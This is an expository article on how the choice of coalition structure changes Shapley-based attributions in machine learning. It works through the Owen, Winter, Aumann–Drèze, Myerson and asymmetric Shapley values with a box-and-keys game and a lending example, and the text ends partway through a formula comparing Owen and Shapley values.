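# Why the choice of coalition structure changes Shapley-based attributions in machine learning

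## The Shapley value and its use in machine learning

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a jointly produced result among the parties that produced it. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in *A value for n-person games* (1953) as part of cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of participants can achieve together. Machine learning researchers use it to divide credit for what a model does among the input features behind a prediction, the examples in a training set, or the parts of a neural network.

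The scores depend on what the analyst chooses to count as one participant before calculating them. An analyst can treat ten hospitals' patient records as thousands of contributions or as ten, and can score a postcode and a city separately or as one item, location. Game theorists call a division of the participants into groups a *coalition structure*. Changing it can change the credit of both the regrouped items and the others, even though the model and its output stay the same.

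### Players, coalitions and worth

A cooperative game has two ingredients. One is a finite set $N$ of *players*, the units that receive credit. The other is a *worth function* $v$, which gives a number to every *coalition*, meaning every subset of the players. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, use the example of a company whose profit on a given day, $v(S)$, depends on the set $S$ of employees who come to work. By convention the empty coalition is worth nothing, $v(\emptyset)=0$. (Much of the literature says "characteristic function", "value function" or "utility function" for the same object.)

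A player's *marginal contribution* to a coalition is the change in worth when that player joins:

$$v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$$

A player's marginal contribution usually depends on the coalition $S$ it joins, so dividing the credit is not trivial. Take a game with three players, where A is a locked box and B1 and B2 are copies of its key. A coalition produces 1 if it contains A and at least one key, and 0 otherwise. B1's marginal contribution is 1 when it joins {A} but 0 when it joins {A, B2}, because B2 has already opened the box.

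### Averaging over arrival orders

Shapley's answer is an average. Imagine the players entering an empty room one at a time, each taking as credit the change in worth at the moment of entry. Do this for every possible order of entry and average the results. With $n$ players there are $n!$ orders, and if $P_i^\pi$ stands for the players who come before $i$ in order $\pi$, the Shapley value of $i$ is

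$$\phi_i(v)=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Bigl(v(P_i^\pi\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^\pi)\Bigr)$$

For the box and its keys there are six orders:

| Order of arrival | A | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B1, B2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A, B2, B1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B1, A, B2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B2, A, B1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B1, B2, A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B2, B1, A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

A gets the credit whenever at least one key comes before it, which happens in four of the six orders. Each key gets the credit only when it comes second, immediately after A.

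A second version of the formula sorts the orders by who has already arrived. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the counting argument: to make exactly the members of $S$ precede $i$, put the members of $S$ in some order, then place $i$, then put the rest in some order. That can happen in $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!$ ways, so

$$\phi_i(v)=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{S\subseteq N,\ i\notin S}|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!\,\Bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\Bigr)$$

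In A's Shapley value, the coalitions {B1} and {B2} each have weight 1/6 and {B1, B2} has weight 1/3. A's marginal contribution to each is 1, so the value is again 2/3.

Exact calculation can require the worth of all $2^n$ coalitions, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features. With more features, analysts mostly estimate the values, for instance by averaging over randomly drawn orders. A larger sample reduces the sampling noise in these estimates but not the differences that come from the choice of players.

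### The axioms and the uniqueness theorem

Averaging over orders looks like one recipe among many. An obvious rival is *leave-one-out*, which scores each player by the loss when that player alone drops out of the full set. In the box game it gives A everything and the keys nothing, since each key is dispensable as long as the other remains. What singles out Shapley's recipe is a theorem about four conditions, or axioms:

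- Efficiency: the shares add up to the worth of the full set, $\sum_{i\in N}\phi_i(v)=v(N)$.
- Symmetry: interchangeable players get equal shares. If $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S\cup\{j\})$ for every $S$ containing neither $i$ nor $j$, then $\phi_i(v)=\phi_j(v)$.
- Null player: a player that adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing. If $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S)$ for every $S$ without $i$, then $\phi_i(v)=0$.
- Additivity: for the sum of two games, each player's share is the sum of its shares in the two, $\phi_i(v+w)=\phi_i(v)+\phi_i(w)$.

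For a given finite set of players, the formula above is the only rule that satisfies all four conditions in every game. Shapley listed three conditions because one of his combined efficiency with the null player condition (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Shapley value*). His 1953 proof covered superadditive games, in which two separate coalitions are never worth less together than apart. Dubey's *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value* (1975) gave a simpler proof for all games. Machine learning needs the more general proof because adding mislabelled examples to a training set can easily make the model worse.

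The proof is short enough to follow on the example. For any coalition $T$, let $u_T$ be the game in which a coalition is worth 1 if it contains all of $T$ and 0 otherwise. Players outside $T$ are null players, so they get nothing. Players inside $T$ are interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency each gets $1/|T|$. Every worth function is a weighted sum of such games, in exactly one way, and additivity then settles the shares. The box game breaks up as

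$$v=u_{\{A,B1\}}+u_{\{A,B2\}}-u_{\{A,B1,B2\}}$$

where the last term corrects for double counting when both keys are present. A's share is 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and each key's is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

All four conditions are needed to determine the Shapley value. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), who brought the Shapley value to training data in *What is your data worth?*, state that symmetry, additivity and the null player condition alone are enough to fix the formula up to a constant. But leave-one-out also satisfies those three. It fails efficiency because, if two players are both indispensable to an output of 1, it gives each of them 1, for a total of 2.

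The theorem starts from a fixed list of players. Efficiency adds up over that list, symmetry compares its members, and "any coalition" in the null player condition means any subset of it. Swapping the axioms does not remove the dependence. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, reached the same formula with a monotonicity condition in place of additivity and the null player condition, and Young's argument also begins by fixing $N$. So the theorem fixes one rule for each list and is silent on which list to use. Suppose someone puts the two keys on a ring and enters them as a single player B. Now A and B are both necessary, and symmetry gives them 1/2 each. A has fallen from 2/3 to 1/2, and the keys together have risen from 1/3 to 1/2. Both answers are Shapley values, and the theorem certifies each as the only one that satisfies the axioms for its own list. (Whether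 the axioms deserve their authority in machine learning is a separate dispute.)

### Features, training data and components

Chen and colleagues point out that an analyst must define a cooperative game before applying the Shapley value to a machine learning model. This means specifying the players and the value of each coalition. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) treats the three main uses as versions of one problem, and they differ mostly in how the analyst makes these two choices.

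When the players are input features, the trained model stays fixed. A coalition's worth is the model's output for one input with all features outside the coalition masked. Subtracting the output with every feature masked makes the empty coalition worth 0, so by efficiency the scores sum to the difference between the actual prediction and the fully masked output. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) describes a different feature game for feature selection, in which the analyst trains a new model on each subset of features and measures how well it fits.

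When the players are training data, a coalition's worth is the test score of a model trained on that coalition alone. A player can be a single example or a group of examples. Ghorbani and Zou predicted colon cancer from the records of 3,180 people in UK Biobank, a large British health database, and treated each of the 22 health centres that had collected the records as a player. The Nottingham centre's value was clearly negative. They could instead have treated each person as a player, which would have made a game of 3,180 players. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) also groups examples, treating each data owner as one player, and studies how an owner's value changes as the number of other owners grows.

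Retraining on many subsets is impractical for a large language model. It also measures a dataset's average value to a training procedure, while users may want to know its value to one particular model. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) addresses both problems by changing the worth function. For each step of a single real training run, it estimates how much the validation loss would have changed if only the examples in the coalition had contributed to that step's update. The coalition's worth is the sum of these changes over all steps. The paper demonstrates the method on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI.

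Components are the third kind of player. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, scored 17,216 filters (small pattern detectors) in Inception-v3, an image classifier, using the network's accuracy as the worth of each coalition. They switched a filter off, or *ablated* it, by holding its output at its average over a set of validation images. They left the other weights unchanged because even light retraining for every coalition would have required too much computation. The choice of players is especially open for components. Zhang and colleagues note that a component can be a neuron, an attention head (a unit in a language model that moves information between words), a whole layer, or a *circuit*, a subnetwork that may span several layers.

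### What absence means

Leaving a feature out of a trained model is harder than leaving an example out of a training set, because the model still requires a value for that feature. Chen and colleagues describe three common ways to supply one. The first is to insert a fixed baseline value, such as zero or the average. The second is to draw replacements from the whole dataset, ignoring the features that are present, and average the model's outputs. The third is to draw replacements that fit the features that are present, so that a tall person gets a plausible weight. The last two can give different results unless the features are statistically independent. Conditioning on the present features also spreads credit among correlated features, including ones the model never uses.

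A baseline can also mislead by making attributions depend on how a feature is coded. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a linear model takes height, weight and gender, and the baseline is all zeros. If men are coded as 0, gender gets a score of 0 for a male subject. If men are coded as 1 in an otherwise equivalent model, gender gets −10 for the same man, even though the prediction is the same.

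None of this involves grouping, since the players in both versions of the gender example are the same three features. An analyst can also merge two features into one player and keep the same baseline. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) sorts 26 explanation methods by how they remove features, which behaviour of the model they examine, and how they summarise each feature's influence. It also recombines those choices to build and compare more than 60 new methods. Sarpong and Commey organise their survey around five choices, including the worth function and the baseline. Neither scheme separately lists the choice of which items count as one player, though both depend on it.

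### Coalition structures

A coalition structure is a *partition* $\{G_1,\dots,G_m\}$ of the player set $N$ into non-empty groups, with every player in exactly one group. The analyst fixes it before dividing any credit. Game theorists also call each group an "a priori union". A coalition need not be one of these groups. In the box game with the structure {A}, {B1, B2}, the pair {A, B1} is still a coalition with a worth of 1, but it is not a group.

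Lending shows how little the data settle the matter. US law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants why, which is one reason for the interest in explaining credit models. Suppose a lender's model uses six features. Here are two reasonable ways to group them:

| Feature | By source of the data | By what the lender wants to know |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Application form | Ability to repay |
| Amount requested | Application form | Ability to repay |
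| Years in current job | Application form | Reliability |
| Postcode | Application form | Location |
| Card balances | Credit bureau | Ability to repay |
| Missed payments | Credit bureau | Reliability |

The first grouping suits a lender deciding whether the credit bureau's data are worth paying for, and the second suits a letter to a rejected applicant. Card balances are grouped with missed payments in one and with income in the other, and the model gives no reason to prefer either grouping. Six features can be partitioned in 203 ways. Most of these make little sense, but many are defensible.

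The Shapley formula has only two inputs, the player list and the worth function, so it has no input for how the features are grouped. An analyst can merge each group into a single player, but then the individual features no longer have scores. The alternative is a rule that takes the partition into groups as a third input and still scores every player. Winter's handbook chapter *The Shapley value* (2002) surveys several such extensions, of which the Owen value is the best known.

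## The Owen value and other ways to build groups into a game

Guillermo Owen introduced the Owen value in *Values of games with a priori unions* (1977). Casajus (2006), in *An efficient value for TU games with a cooperation structure*, describes the groups as bargaining blocs. All the players still produce the total together, and the groups matter only when the players divide it. The same partition has a different meaning under other rules, which can give the box and its two keys very different scores.

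### Arrival in groups

The simplest definition adds one rule to Shapley's arrival procedure: once one member of a group has entered, the rest of that group must follow before anyone else does. If $\Pi(\mathcal G)$ is the set of orders that obey this rule for the coalition structure $\mathcal G$, the Owen value of player $i$ is the average over those orders alone:

$$\mathrm{Ow}_i(v,\mathcal G)=\frac{1}{|\Pi(\mathcal G)|}\sum_{\pi\in\Pi(\mathcal G)}\Bigl(v(P_i^\pi\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^\pi)\Bigr)$$

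In the game with box A and keys B1 and B2, pairing any two players leaves four of the six orders:

| Order of arrival | Player who gets the credit | Permitted by {A}, {B1, B2} | Permitted by {A, B1}, {B2} |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B1, B2 | B1 | yes | yes |
| A, B2, B1 | B2 | yes | no |
| B1, A, B2 | A | no | yes |
| B2, A, B1 | A | no | yes |
| B1, B2, A | A | yes | no |
| B2, B1, A | A | yes | yes |

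If the keys B1 and B2 form one group, A gets the credit in two of the four permitted orders and each key gets it in one, so the Owen values of A, B1 and B2 are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. If A and B1 form a group instead, A gets the credit in three orders, B1 in one and B2 in none, so the values are 3/4, 1/4 and 0. The Shapley values, computed without groups, were 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

B2's zero is surprising because B1 and B2 are interchangeable in the game, and B2 isn't a null player, since it adds 1 when it joins A. But B2 adds value only when it arrives after A and before B1, which can't happen in any order that keeps A and B1 together.

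Fulop (2024), in *Levels Structures for Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, works through the same game with two interchangeable image features in place of the keys, and argues that 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 match the model's functioning better than the Shapley values do. That is plausible for a reader who thinks of the images as one thing, but the argument depends on putting the two substitutes in the same group. Owen's definition also allows the grouping {A, B1}, {B2}.

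### The double sum

The average over orders has an equivalent version that lists coalitions instead. Number the groups $1,\dots,m$, let $M$ be the set of these numbers, and suppose that $i$ belongs to group $G_k$. For any set $R$ of other groups, write $Q_R$ for all the players in them. Then, in the form that He, Shan and Zhou (2025) give in *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value*,

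$$\mathrm{Ow}_i(v,\mathcal G)=\sum_{R\subseteq M\setminus\{k\}}\ \sum_{K\subseteq G_k\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|R|!\,(m-|R|-1)!}{m!}\cdot\frac{|K|!\,(|G_k|-|K|-1)!}{|G_k|!}\Bigl(v(Q_R\cup K\cup\{i\})-v(Q_R\cup K)\Bigr)$$

One fraction is the probability that exactly the groups in $R$ arrive before $i$'s group, and the other is the probability that exactly the players in $K$ arrive before $i$ within that group. They multiply because the order of the groups and the order inside a group are independent. For B1 in the structure {A}, {B1, B2}, the only nonzero term is the one where A has arrived and B2 has not. Its weight is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

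The formula uses only coalitions in which every group other than $i$'s own is either fully present or fully absent, while $i$'s own group can be present in part. In the lending example, the Shapley value for card balances compares the model's output with and without card balances for 32 coalitions of the other five features. If the lender groups the features by source, only four of the 32 remain: no other features, missed payments alone, the whole application form, and all five. The score for card balances then never depends on the model's output when income is present and postcode is absent, since both come from the application form. If the lender groups by purpose instead, 16 coalitions remain, and some of them contain income without postcode.

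*Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), a guide to choosing such rules for explaining AI systems, motivates the restriction by assuming that some coalitions would never form in practice. This makes sense for political parties, whose members vote together. It is harder to apply to features, because an analyst can run the credit model with income and without postcode under either grouping. Grouping by source only leaves that result out of the score for card balances.

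Leaving coalitions out also reduces computation. The double sum needs $2^{m+|G_k|-2}$ comparisons for one player, while the Shapley value needs $2^{n-1}$. With 20 features in five groups of four, that is 128 comparisons instead of 524,288.

### Dividing between the groups and then within them

A third definition applies the Shapley value twice. The first application is to the *quotient game*, in which each group is a single player and a set $R$ of groups is worth what all their members are worth together, $v^{\mathcal G}(R)=v(Q_R)$. This gives each group a total, which the second application divides among the group's members.

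To find the shares, ask what the group would have received if only some of its members had turned up. Let a subset $K$ stand in for the whole of $G_k$ while every other group stays complete, and work out the Shapley value of the stand-in:

$$w_k(K)=\sum_{R\subseteq M\setminus\{k\}}\frac{|R|!\,(m-|R|-1)!}{m!}\Bigl(v(Q_R\cup K)-v(Q_R)\Bigr)$$

This makes $w_k$ a worth function on the members of $G_k$, and the Owen value of $i$ is the Shapley value of $i$ in that smaller game. The double sum follows because $v(Q_R)$ cancels in $w_k(K\cup\{i\}) - w_k(K)$.

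For the structure {A, B1}, {B2}, the smaller game has two players. If A represents its group alone, A and B2 need each other, so A would receive 1/2. If B1 represents the group alone, there are two keys and no box, so B1 would receive 0. A and B1 together receive 1. Averaging each player's contribution over the two orders in which A and B1 can join gives A (1/2 + 1)/2 = 3/4 and B1 (0 + 1/2)/2 = 1/4. A gets more because it could open with B2's help instead, while B1 has no alternative to A.

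Whether outside opportunities should affect the split inside a group is a choice, and the *two-step Shapley value* leaves them out. Each member first gets its Shapley value in the game played by its own group alone. The members then share equally the difference between what the group receives in the quotient game and what it earns alone. For {A, B1}, {B2}, this gives 1/2 to A, 1/2 to B1 and 0 to B2, because A and B1 need each other when B2 is absent. The group totals are the same as the Owen value's, and only the split inside the group differs.

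*Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) shows that both rules belong to a larger family. Each member combines a rule for dividing between groups, a rule for dividing within them, and a way of building the smaller games. Some members use the Banzhaf value, which averages a player's marginal contributions with equal weight on every coalition, for one or both of the divisions. Not every member is efficient, and the paper derives the conditions that guarantee efficiency.

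The two-step version is also useful for estimation. *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (Sussek and Heindorf, 2026) explains models that predict links in a network from a sequence of past events, each with several features. To score the features of one event, the method draws $k$ random coalitions of the other events and $l$ random coalitions of that event's own features, then runs the model on every combination. The number of model runs grows with $k\cdot l$, whereas for exact calculation it grows exponentially in the number of events plus the number of features.

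### Symmetry within groups and between groups

Owen derived the value from axioms. Three of Shapley's four carry over: efficiency, additivity, and the null player condition. Symmetry does not, and two narrower conditions take its place. Khmelnitskaya and Yanovskaya (2005), in *Owen coalitional value without additivity axiom*, state them in a wording due to the game theorist Eyal Winter:

- Symmetry within groups: if two players in the same group are interchangeable in $v$, they get equal shares.
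- Symmetry between groups: if two groups are interchangeable in the quotient game, their members' shares add up to the same total.

Uniqueness follows much as it did for the Shapley value. In the game $u_T$, which produces 1 only when all of $T$ is present, the groups that contain at least one member of $T$ are interchangeable in the quotient game. These groups therefore split the 1 equally, and the members of $T$ in each group split its share equally. Additivity extends the result to every other game.

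When the structure is {A, B1}, {B2}, neither symmetry condition requires B1 and B2 to get equal scores. Symmetry within groups doesn't apply because the keys are in different groups. Symmetry between groups doesn't apply because {A, B1} can open the box alone and {B2} can't, so the two groups aren't interchangeable. An analyst who reports Owen values can still claim that interchangeable features *in the same group* get equal credit, but can't claim this for interchangeable features in general.

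Symmetry between groups also has a drawback, because it ignores how many players a group has. Suppose a different box opens only with A, B1 and B2 together. The three are equally indispensable, so the Shapley value gives each of them 1/3. If B1 and B2 are grouped, the Owen value gives A 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each. Grouping therefore lowers their shares, whereas it raised those of the two spare keys. Rules that weight groups by size avoid this loss.

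He and colleagues have shown that a weaker condition can replace symmetry between groups. It applies only when every player in one group and every player in the other are mutually dependent, meaning that neither adds anything to a coalition without the other. They illustrate this with a group of manufacturers and a group of sales channels. The Owen value is again the only value that satisfies this condition, the four remaining axioms, and a further condition on how shares carry over between similar games. But the weaker condition still requires 1/2 for A in the box that needs all three players, because A and each of the other two are mutually dependent there.

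Additivity has drawn a different complaint from Khmelnitskaya and Yanovskaya, who call it a beautiful mathematical statement that expresses no fairness property. Casajus makes much the same point. Khmelnitskaya and Yanovskaya replace both additivity and the null player condition with Young's requirement that a player's share depend only on its own marginal contributions. Together with efficiency and the two symmetry conditions, this requirement also singles out the Owen value. Additivity still has some use in machine learning, because when an ensemble averages the outputs of two models, additivity and the proportional scaling that goes with it make the ensemble's scores the average of the two models' scores.

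Hart and Kurz (1983), in *Endogenous Formation of Coalitions*, wanted to predict which groups players would form, so they first needed to know what each player would get in any given structure. Casajus reports that they gave alternative axioms for the Owen value, still including additivity, and used the value to study which structures are stable. In the box game, A gets 3/4 if it pairs with a key, 2/3 if nobody pairs, and 1/2 if the keys pair with each other. A key gets 1/4 in either kind of pair and nothing if the other key pairs with A. Companies that contribute training data could act on incentives like these, but input features can't, so the analyst alone chooses the structure for features.

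### Group totals

The members' Owen values always add up to the group's Shapley value in the quotient game:

$$\sum_{i\in G_k}\mathrm{Ow}_i(v,\mathcal G)=\phi_k(v^{\mathcal G})$$

Game theorists call this the *quotient property*. It is easiest to see with arrival orders. The members of a group enter one straight after another, so their marginal contributions add up to the worth just after the last member enters minus the worth just before the first does. That difference is the group's marginal contribution in the quotient game. Every order of the groups is equally likely, so the average is the group's Shapley value in that game.

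In the structure {A}, {B1, B2}, the keys' Owen values sum to 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, which is what the keys received as a single player when they were on one ring. Their ordinary Shapley values sum to only 1/3. The Owen value can therefore give an analyst consistent scores for a group and its members, whereas the members' Shapley values generally don't add up to the score the group receives as a single player.

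Sussek and Heindorf chose the Owen value for this reason. They had already built one explainer that scored whole events, and they wanted a second that split each event's score among its features, its timing, and its role in passing on information from more distant parts of the network. With each event treated as a group, the Owen values of its parts add up to the event's score, whereas Shapley values computed with every part as a separate player would not have.

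Consistency in this sense holds for one partition at a time. Naudot and colleagues warn that changing the partition changes the quotient game, so scores from different partitions are not directly comparable. They also point out that a group can score highly either because its members have a strong joint effect or because it contains several features that matter individually. The quotient property doesn't distinguish these cases, because either can produce the same total.

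### One group, no groups, and the average over groupings

The Owen value and the Shapley value are always equal for two coalition structures, the one in which every player is its own group and the one in which all players form a single group. In both, every order of the players keeps the groups together. *Second-Order Productivity, Second-Order Payoffs, and the Owen Value* (Casajus and Tido Takeng, 2021) connects this to the axioms. Symmetry between groups becomes Shapley's ordinary symmetry when every group has one member, and symmetry within groups does so when there is only one group.

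A's score is 2/3 with three singletons, 1/2 or 3/4 with two groups, and 2/3 again when all three players form one group. Coarser grouping therefore does not move the scores steadily away from the Shapley value.

The Shapley value is also an average of Owen values. *The Shapley Value, the Owen Value, and the Veil of Ignorance* (2009) proves that if someone draws the partition at random from any symmetric distribution, the expected Owen value is the Shapley value. A distribution is symmetric if the probability of a partition doesn't depend on which player is which. The result holds because drawing a partition this way, and then a random order that respects it, treats all players alike and so makes all $n!$ orders equally likely. In the box game, A's Owen values under the three ways to form a pair are 1/2, 3/4 and 3/4, which average to its Shapley value of 2/3. B1's are 1/4, 1/4 and 0, which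 average to 1/6.

One could read this as an argument for the Shapley value when an analyst has no idea how the players belong together, but the argument is weaker when the analyst knows something about the grouping. A symmetric distribution gives a group of income and postcode the same probability as a group of income and card balances, and few lenders would consider those groups equally sensible.

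### Groups within groups

Groups are often nested, as when words form phrases and phrases form sentences. Owen had suggested extending his value to such cases, and Winter (1989) developed the extension in *A Value for cooperative games with levels structure of cooperation*. A *level structure* is a sequence of partitions in which every group at one level lies inside a single group at the next level up. The Winter value is a player's average marginal contribution over all orders that keep every group together at every level.

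A box with three keys is enough to show the effect. One key still suffices to open it. Suppose all three keys belong to one company, and B1 and B2 belong to the same department of that company:

| Structure | A | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No groups (Shapley) | 3/4 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| {A}, {B1, B2, B3} (Owen) | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| The same, with {B1, B2} as a group inside the keys (Winter) | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

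When A arrives before the keys, the first key to arrive gets the credit. The department arrives as a block, so B3 is the first key with probability 1/2, and B1 and B2 with probability 1/4 each. B3 therefore gets twice the credit of B1 or B2, even though the keys are identical, because it isn't grouped with another key. The keys' total stays at 1/2. Fulop cites a theorem by Winter that a group's total doesn't depend on how the analyst subdivides it at lower levels.

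The symmetry conditions also become more local. Under Khmelnitskaya and Yanovskaya's condition for groups, two groups at the same level get equal totals if they are interchangeable in the quotient game for that level *and* lie inside the same group at every higher level. B3 and the department {B1, B2} meet both requirements, and each gets 1/4.

Winter's kind of example was trade, with municipalities inside regions, regions inside countries, and countries inside free trade areas. In machine learning, Miroshnikov and colleagues build the levels from data, by merging features step by step according to how strongly they depend on one another. The height at which two features merge then expresses the strength of their relationship. (Software for image and text models also computes Winter values, often under the name of Owen values.)

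### Groups that divide only their own earnings

The Owen value, the Winter value and the Shapley value all share out the worth of the full set, $v(N)$. There are other rules that also start from a game plus some structure but use the structure to limit production, or to impose a sequence. Their results for the box with two keys are quite different:

| Rule | Structure | A | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
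| Owen | {A}, {B1, B2} | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Owen | {A, B1}, {B2} | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Aumann–Drèze | {A}, {B1, B2} | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Aumann–Drèze | {A, B1}, {B2} | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Myerson | Links A–B1 and B1–B2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Asymmetric Shapley | B1 always before B2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The Aumann–Drèze value is the oldest of the rules for partitions. Aumann and Drèze (1974), in *Cooperative Games with Coalition Structures*, require each group to divide exactly what it earns by itself, $v(G_k)$. They prove that the only rule that meets this requirement and satisfies additivity, the null player condition, and a symmetry condition that respects the partition is to compute the Shapley value separately inside each group. If A is in one group and the keys are in another, neither group can open the box and everyone gets 0. If A and B1 form a group, they open it and get 1/2 each. The Owen value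 gave A 3/4 for the same partition because A could have turned to B2, an option that doesn't affect the Aumann–Drèze value.

Another of Aumann and Drèze's examples illustrates the difference. Any two of three players can earn 8 together, all three can earn 9, and a single player earns nothing. Suppose players 1 and 2 meet for lunch without player 3. Aumann and Drèze expect them to agree immediately and take 4 each, because inviting player 3 would reopen the whole negotiation and probably leave everyone with 3. Their value for the partition {1, 2}, {3} gives the players 4, 4 and 0. The Owen value gives them 4.25, 4.25 and 0.5, because it assumes that the pair and player 3 eventually agree to share the full 9.

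The Aumann–Drèze value models groups that work separately. Aumann and Drèze give the example of the academic world, divided into countries. Many professors could earn more abroad but prefer to live at home, and each country's academics divide only that country's salaries. The worth function could include love of one's country, but this is hard to measure and hard to communicate credibly. Aumann and Drèze think the most important reason to omit it may be that the people concerned agree to keep it out of the bargaining, because otherwise those most attached to their country would be paid less.

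The closest case in machine learning would be several consortia of hospitals that each train a model on their own pooled records. Each consortium could then divide the performance of its own model among its members. The rule is poorly suited to explaining a single prediction, because the scores sum to $\sum_k v(G_k)$, which generally differs from that prediction.

### Networks that limit cooperation

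Roger Myerson (1977) replaced the partition with a network. Two players in a coalition can cooperate only if a chain of links connects them and every player along the chain is also in the coalition. If a coalition splits into disconnected pieces, its worth is the sum of what the pieces earn separately. The Myerson value is the Shapley value of the game with these worths.

Suppose A is linked to B1 and B1 to B2, but A and B2 have no direct link. The coalition {A, B2} is now worth 0, because its members are connected only through B1. A coalition now needs both A and B1 to be worth anything, so A and B1 get 1/2 each and B2 gets 0. If each key has its own link to A, every coalition keeps its original worth, and the values are the Shapley values again.

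The Myerson value is the only rule under which each connected part of the network divides exactly what it earns and removing a link changes the shares of the two players at its ends by the same amount. If every pair inside each group has a link and there are no links between groups, the Myerson value equals the Aumann–Drèze value. In Casajus's terms, both rules treat the connected parts as productive units, whereas the Owen value treats the groups as bargaining blocs within one productive unit.

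With a network, a player can also get credit just for connecting others. Casajus considers three productive players, any two of whom can produce 1, and a fourth who adds nothing to any coalition. Players 1 and 2 are not linked to each other, but both are linked to player 4. Player 3 has no links. The Myerson value gives 1/3 each to players 1, 2 and 4. The Owen value, with those three as one group, gives 1/2 each to players 1 and 2 and nothing to player 4, who is still a null player. Casajus proposes a compromise that gives 5/12 each to players 1 and 2 and 1/6 to player 4.

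This suits an organisation in which some people's job is to put others in touch. It is awkward for feature attribution, because a feature that the model ignores could get credit just for its position in the network. Some inputs do have an obvious network, such as neighbouring words in a sentence or adjacent regions in an image. The explanation method C-Shapley scores such inputs using only connected coalitions of nearby features, and is closely related to the Myerson value.

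### Orders that follow causes

The last kind of structure is a sequence. *Asymmetric Shapley values*, which Frye and colleagues proposed for explaining models, replace the uniform average over arrival orders with a weighted one:

$$\phi_i^{(p)}(v)=\sum_{\pi}p(\pi)\Bigl(v(P_i^\pi\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^\pi)\Bigr)$$

where $p$ is any probability distribution over the orders. Efficiency, additivity and the null player condition hold whatever the distribution, because they hold for each order separately. Only symmetry goes. Mathematically, the Owen value has this form too, with $p$ uniform over the orders that keep the groups together.

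Frye and colleagues, however, want to build in causal knowledge, so they give weight only to orders in which causes arrive before their effects. Suppose a locksmith copied key B2 from key B1. B1 must then arrive before B2, which leaves three orders. A gets the credit in two of them and B1 in one, so the values are 2/3 for A, 1/3 for B1 and 0 for B2. B1 now gets all the credit that the two keys used to share. No partition of the three players gives these numbers as Owen values. A partition can require players to arrive next to each other, but not in a particular order.

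In the lending example, years in the current job may raise an applicant's income. If years in the job is always added first, and absent features take values consistent with those present, then its score includes the part of its effect that works through income. Income gets credit only for what it adds once the lender knows how long the applicant has worked there. This may suit a lender who wants to know which circumstances ultimately led to a decision, but probably not one who wants to know which entries on the form the model relies on. The approach also requires knowledge of the causal order, and Fulop notes that such knowledge is usually hard to obtain for complex models.

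## Which interactions make grouping matter

In some games, though not the box with two keys, the Owen value equals the Shapley value under every partition, so grouping the players doesn't change anyone's score. The two values differ because of interactions, which are effects on the worth that require several players at once. Most small interactions don't cause a difference, and a short formula identifies the ones that do.

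### Dividends

The uniqueness proof for the Shapley value broke each game into simple games $u_T$, in which a coalition produces 1 if it contains all of $T$ and 0 otherwise. The weight on $u_T$ is the *dividend* of $T$, often called the Harsanyi dividend after the economist John Harsanyi. It is the part of the worth that arises only when every member of $T$ is present:

$$d(T)=\sum_{S\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|S|}\,v(S),\qquad v(S)=\sum_{\emptyset\neq T\subseteq S}d(T)$$

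Dividends are easiest to calculate in order of coalition size, starting with the smallest. A single player's dividend is what it produces alone. A larger coalition's dividend is its worth minus the dividends of all the smaller coalitions inside it. In the box game, the dividends are the weights found earlier: 1 each for {A, B1} and {A, B2}, −1 for all three players, and 0 for every other coalition.

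For a pair, a positive dividend means that the two players complement each other, and a negative one means that they overlap. The sign is harder to interpret for groups of three or more players. If any one of three identical keys is enough to produce a value of 1, with no box needed, each key has a dividend of 1, each pair has −1, and the trio has +1, even though the keys overlap.

### How each rule splits a dividend

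The uniqueness proofs show how each value divides $u_T$. In any order, the last member of $T$ to arrive gets the credit. The Shapley value gives each member $1/|T|$ of the dividend.

The Owen value splits the dividend equally among the groups that have members in $T$, and then equally among those members within each group. If there are $m_T$ such groups, a member of $T$ in group $G_k$ gets the share

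$$\frac{1}{m_T\,|T\cap G_k|}$$

Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga, in *Bargaining and membership*, use these shares to study when players would want to leave a group. Since both values are additive, subtracting one share from the other and adding up over all coalitions gives the difference between a player's two scores:

$$\mathrm{Ow}_i-\phi_i=\sum_{T\ni i}\left(\frac{1}{m_T\,|T\cap G_k|}-\frac{1}{|T|}\right)d(T)$$

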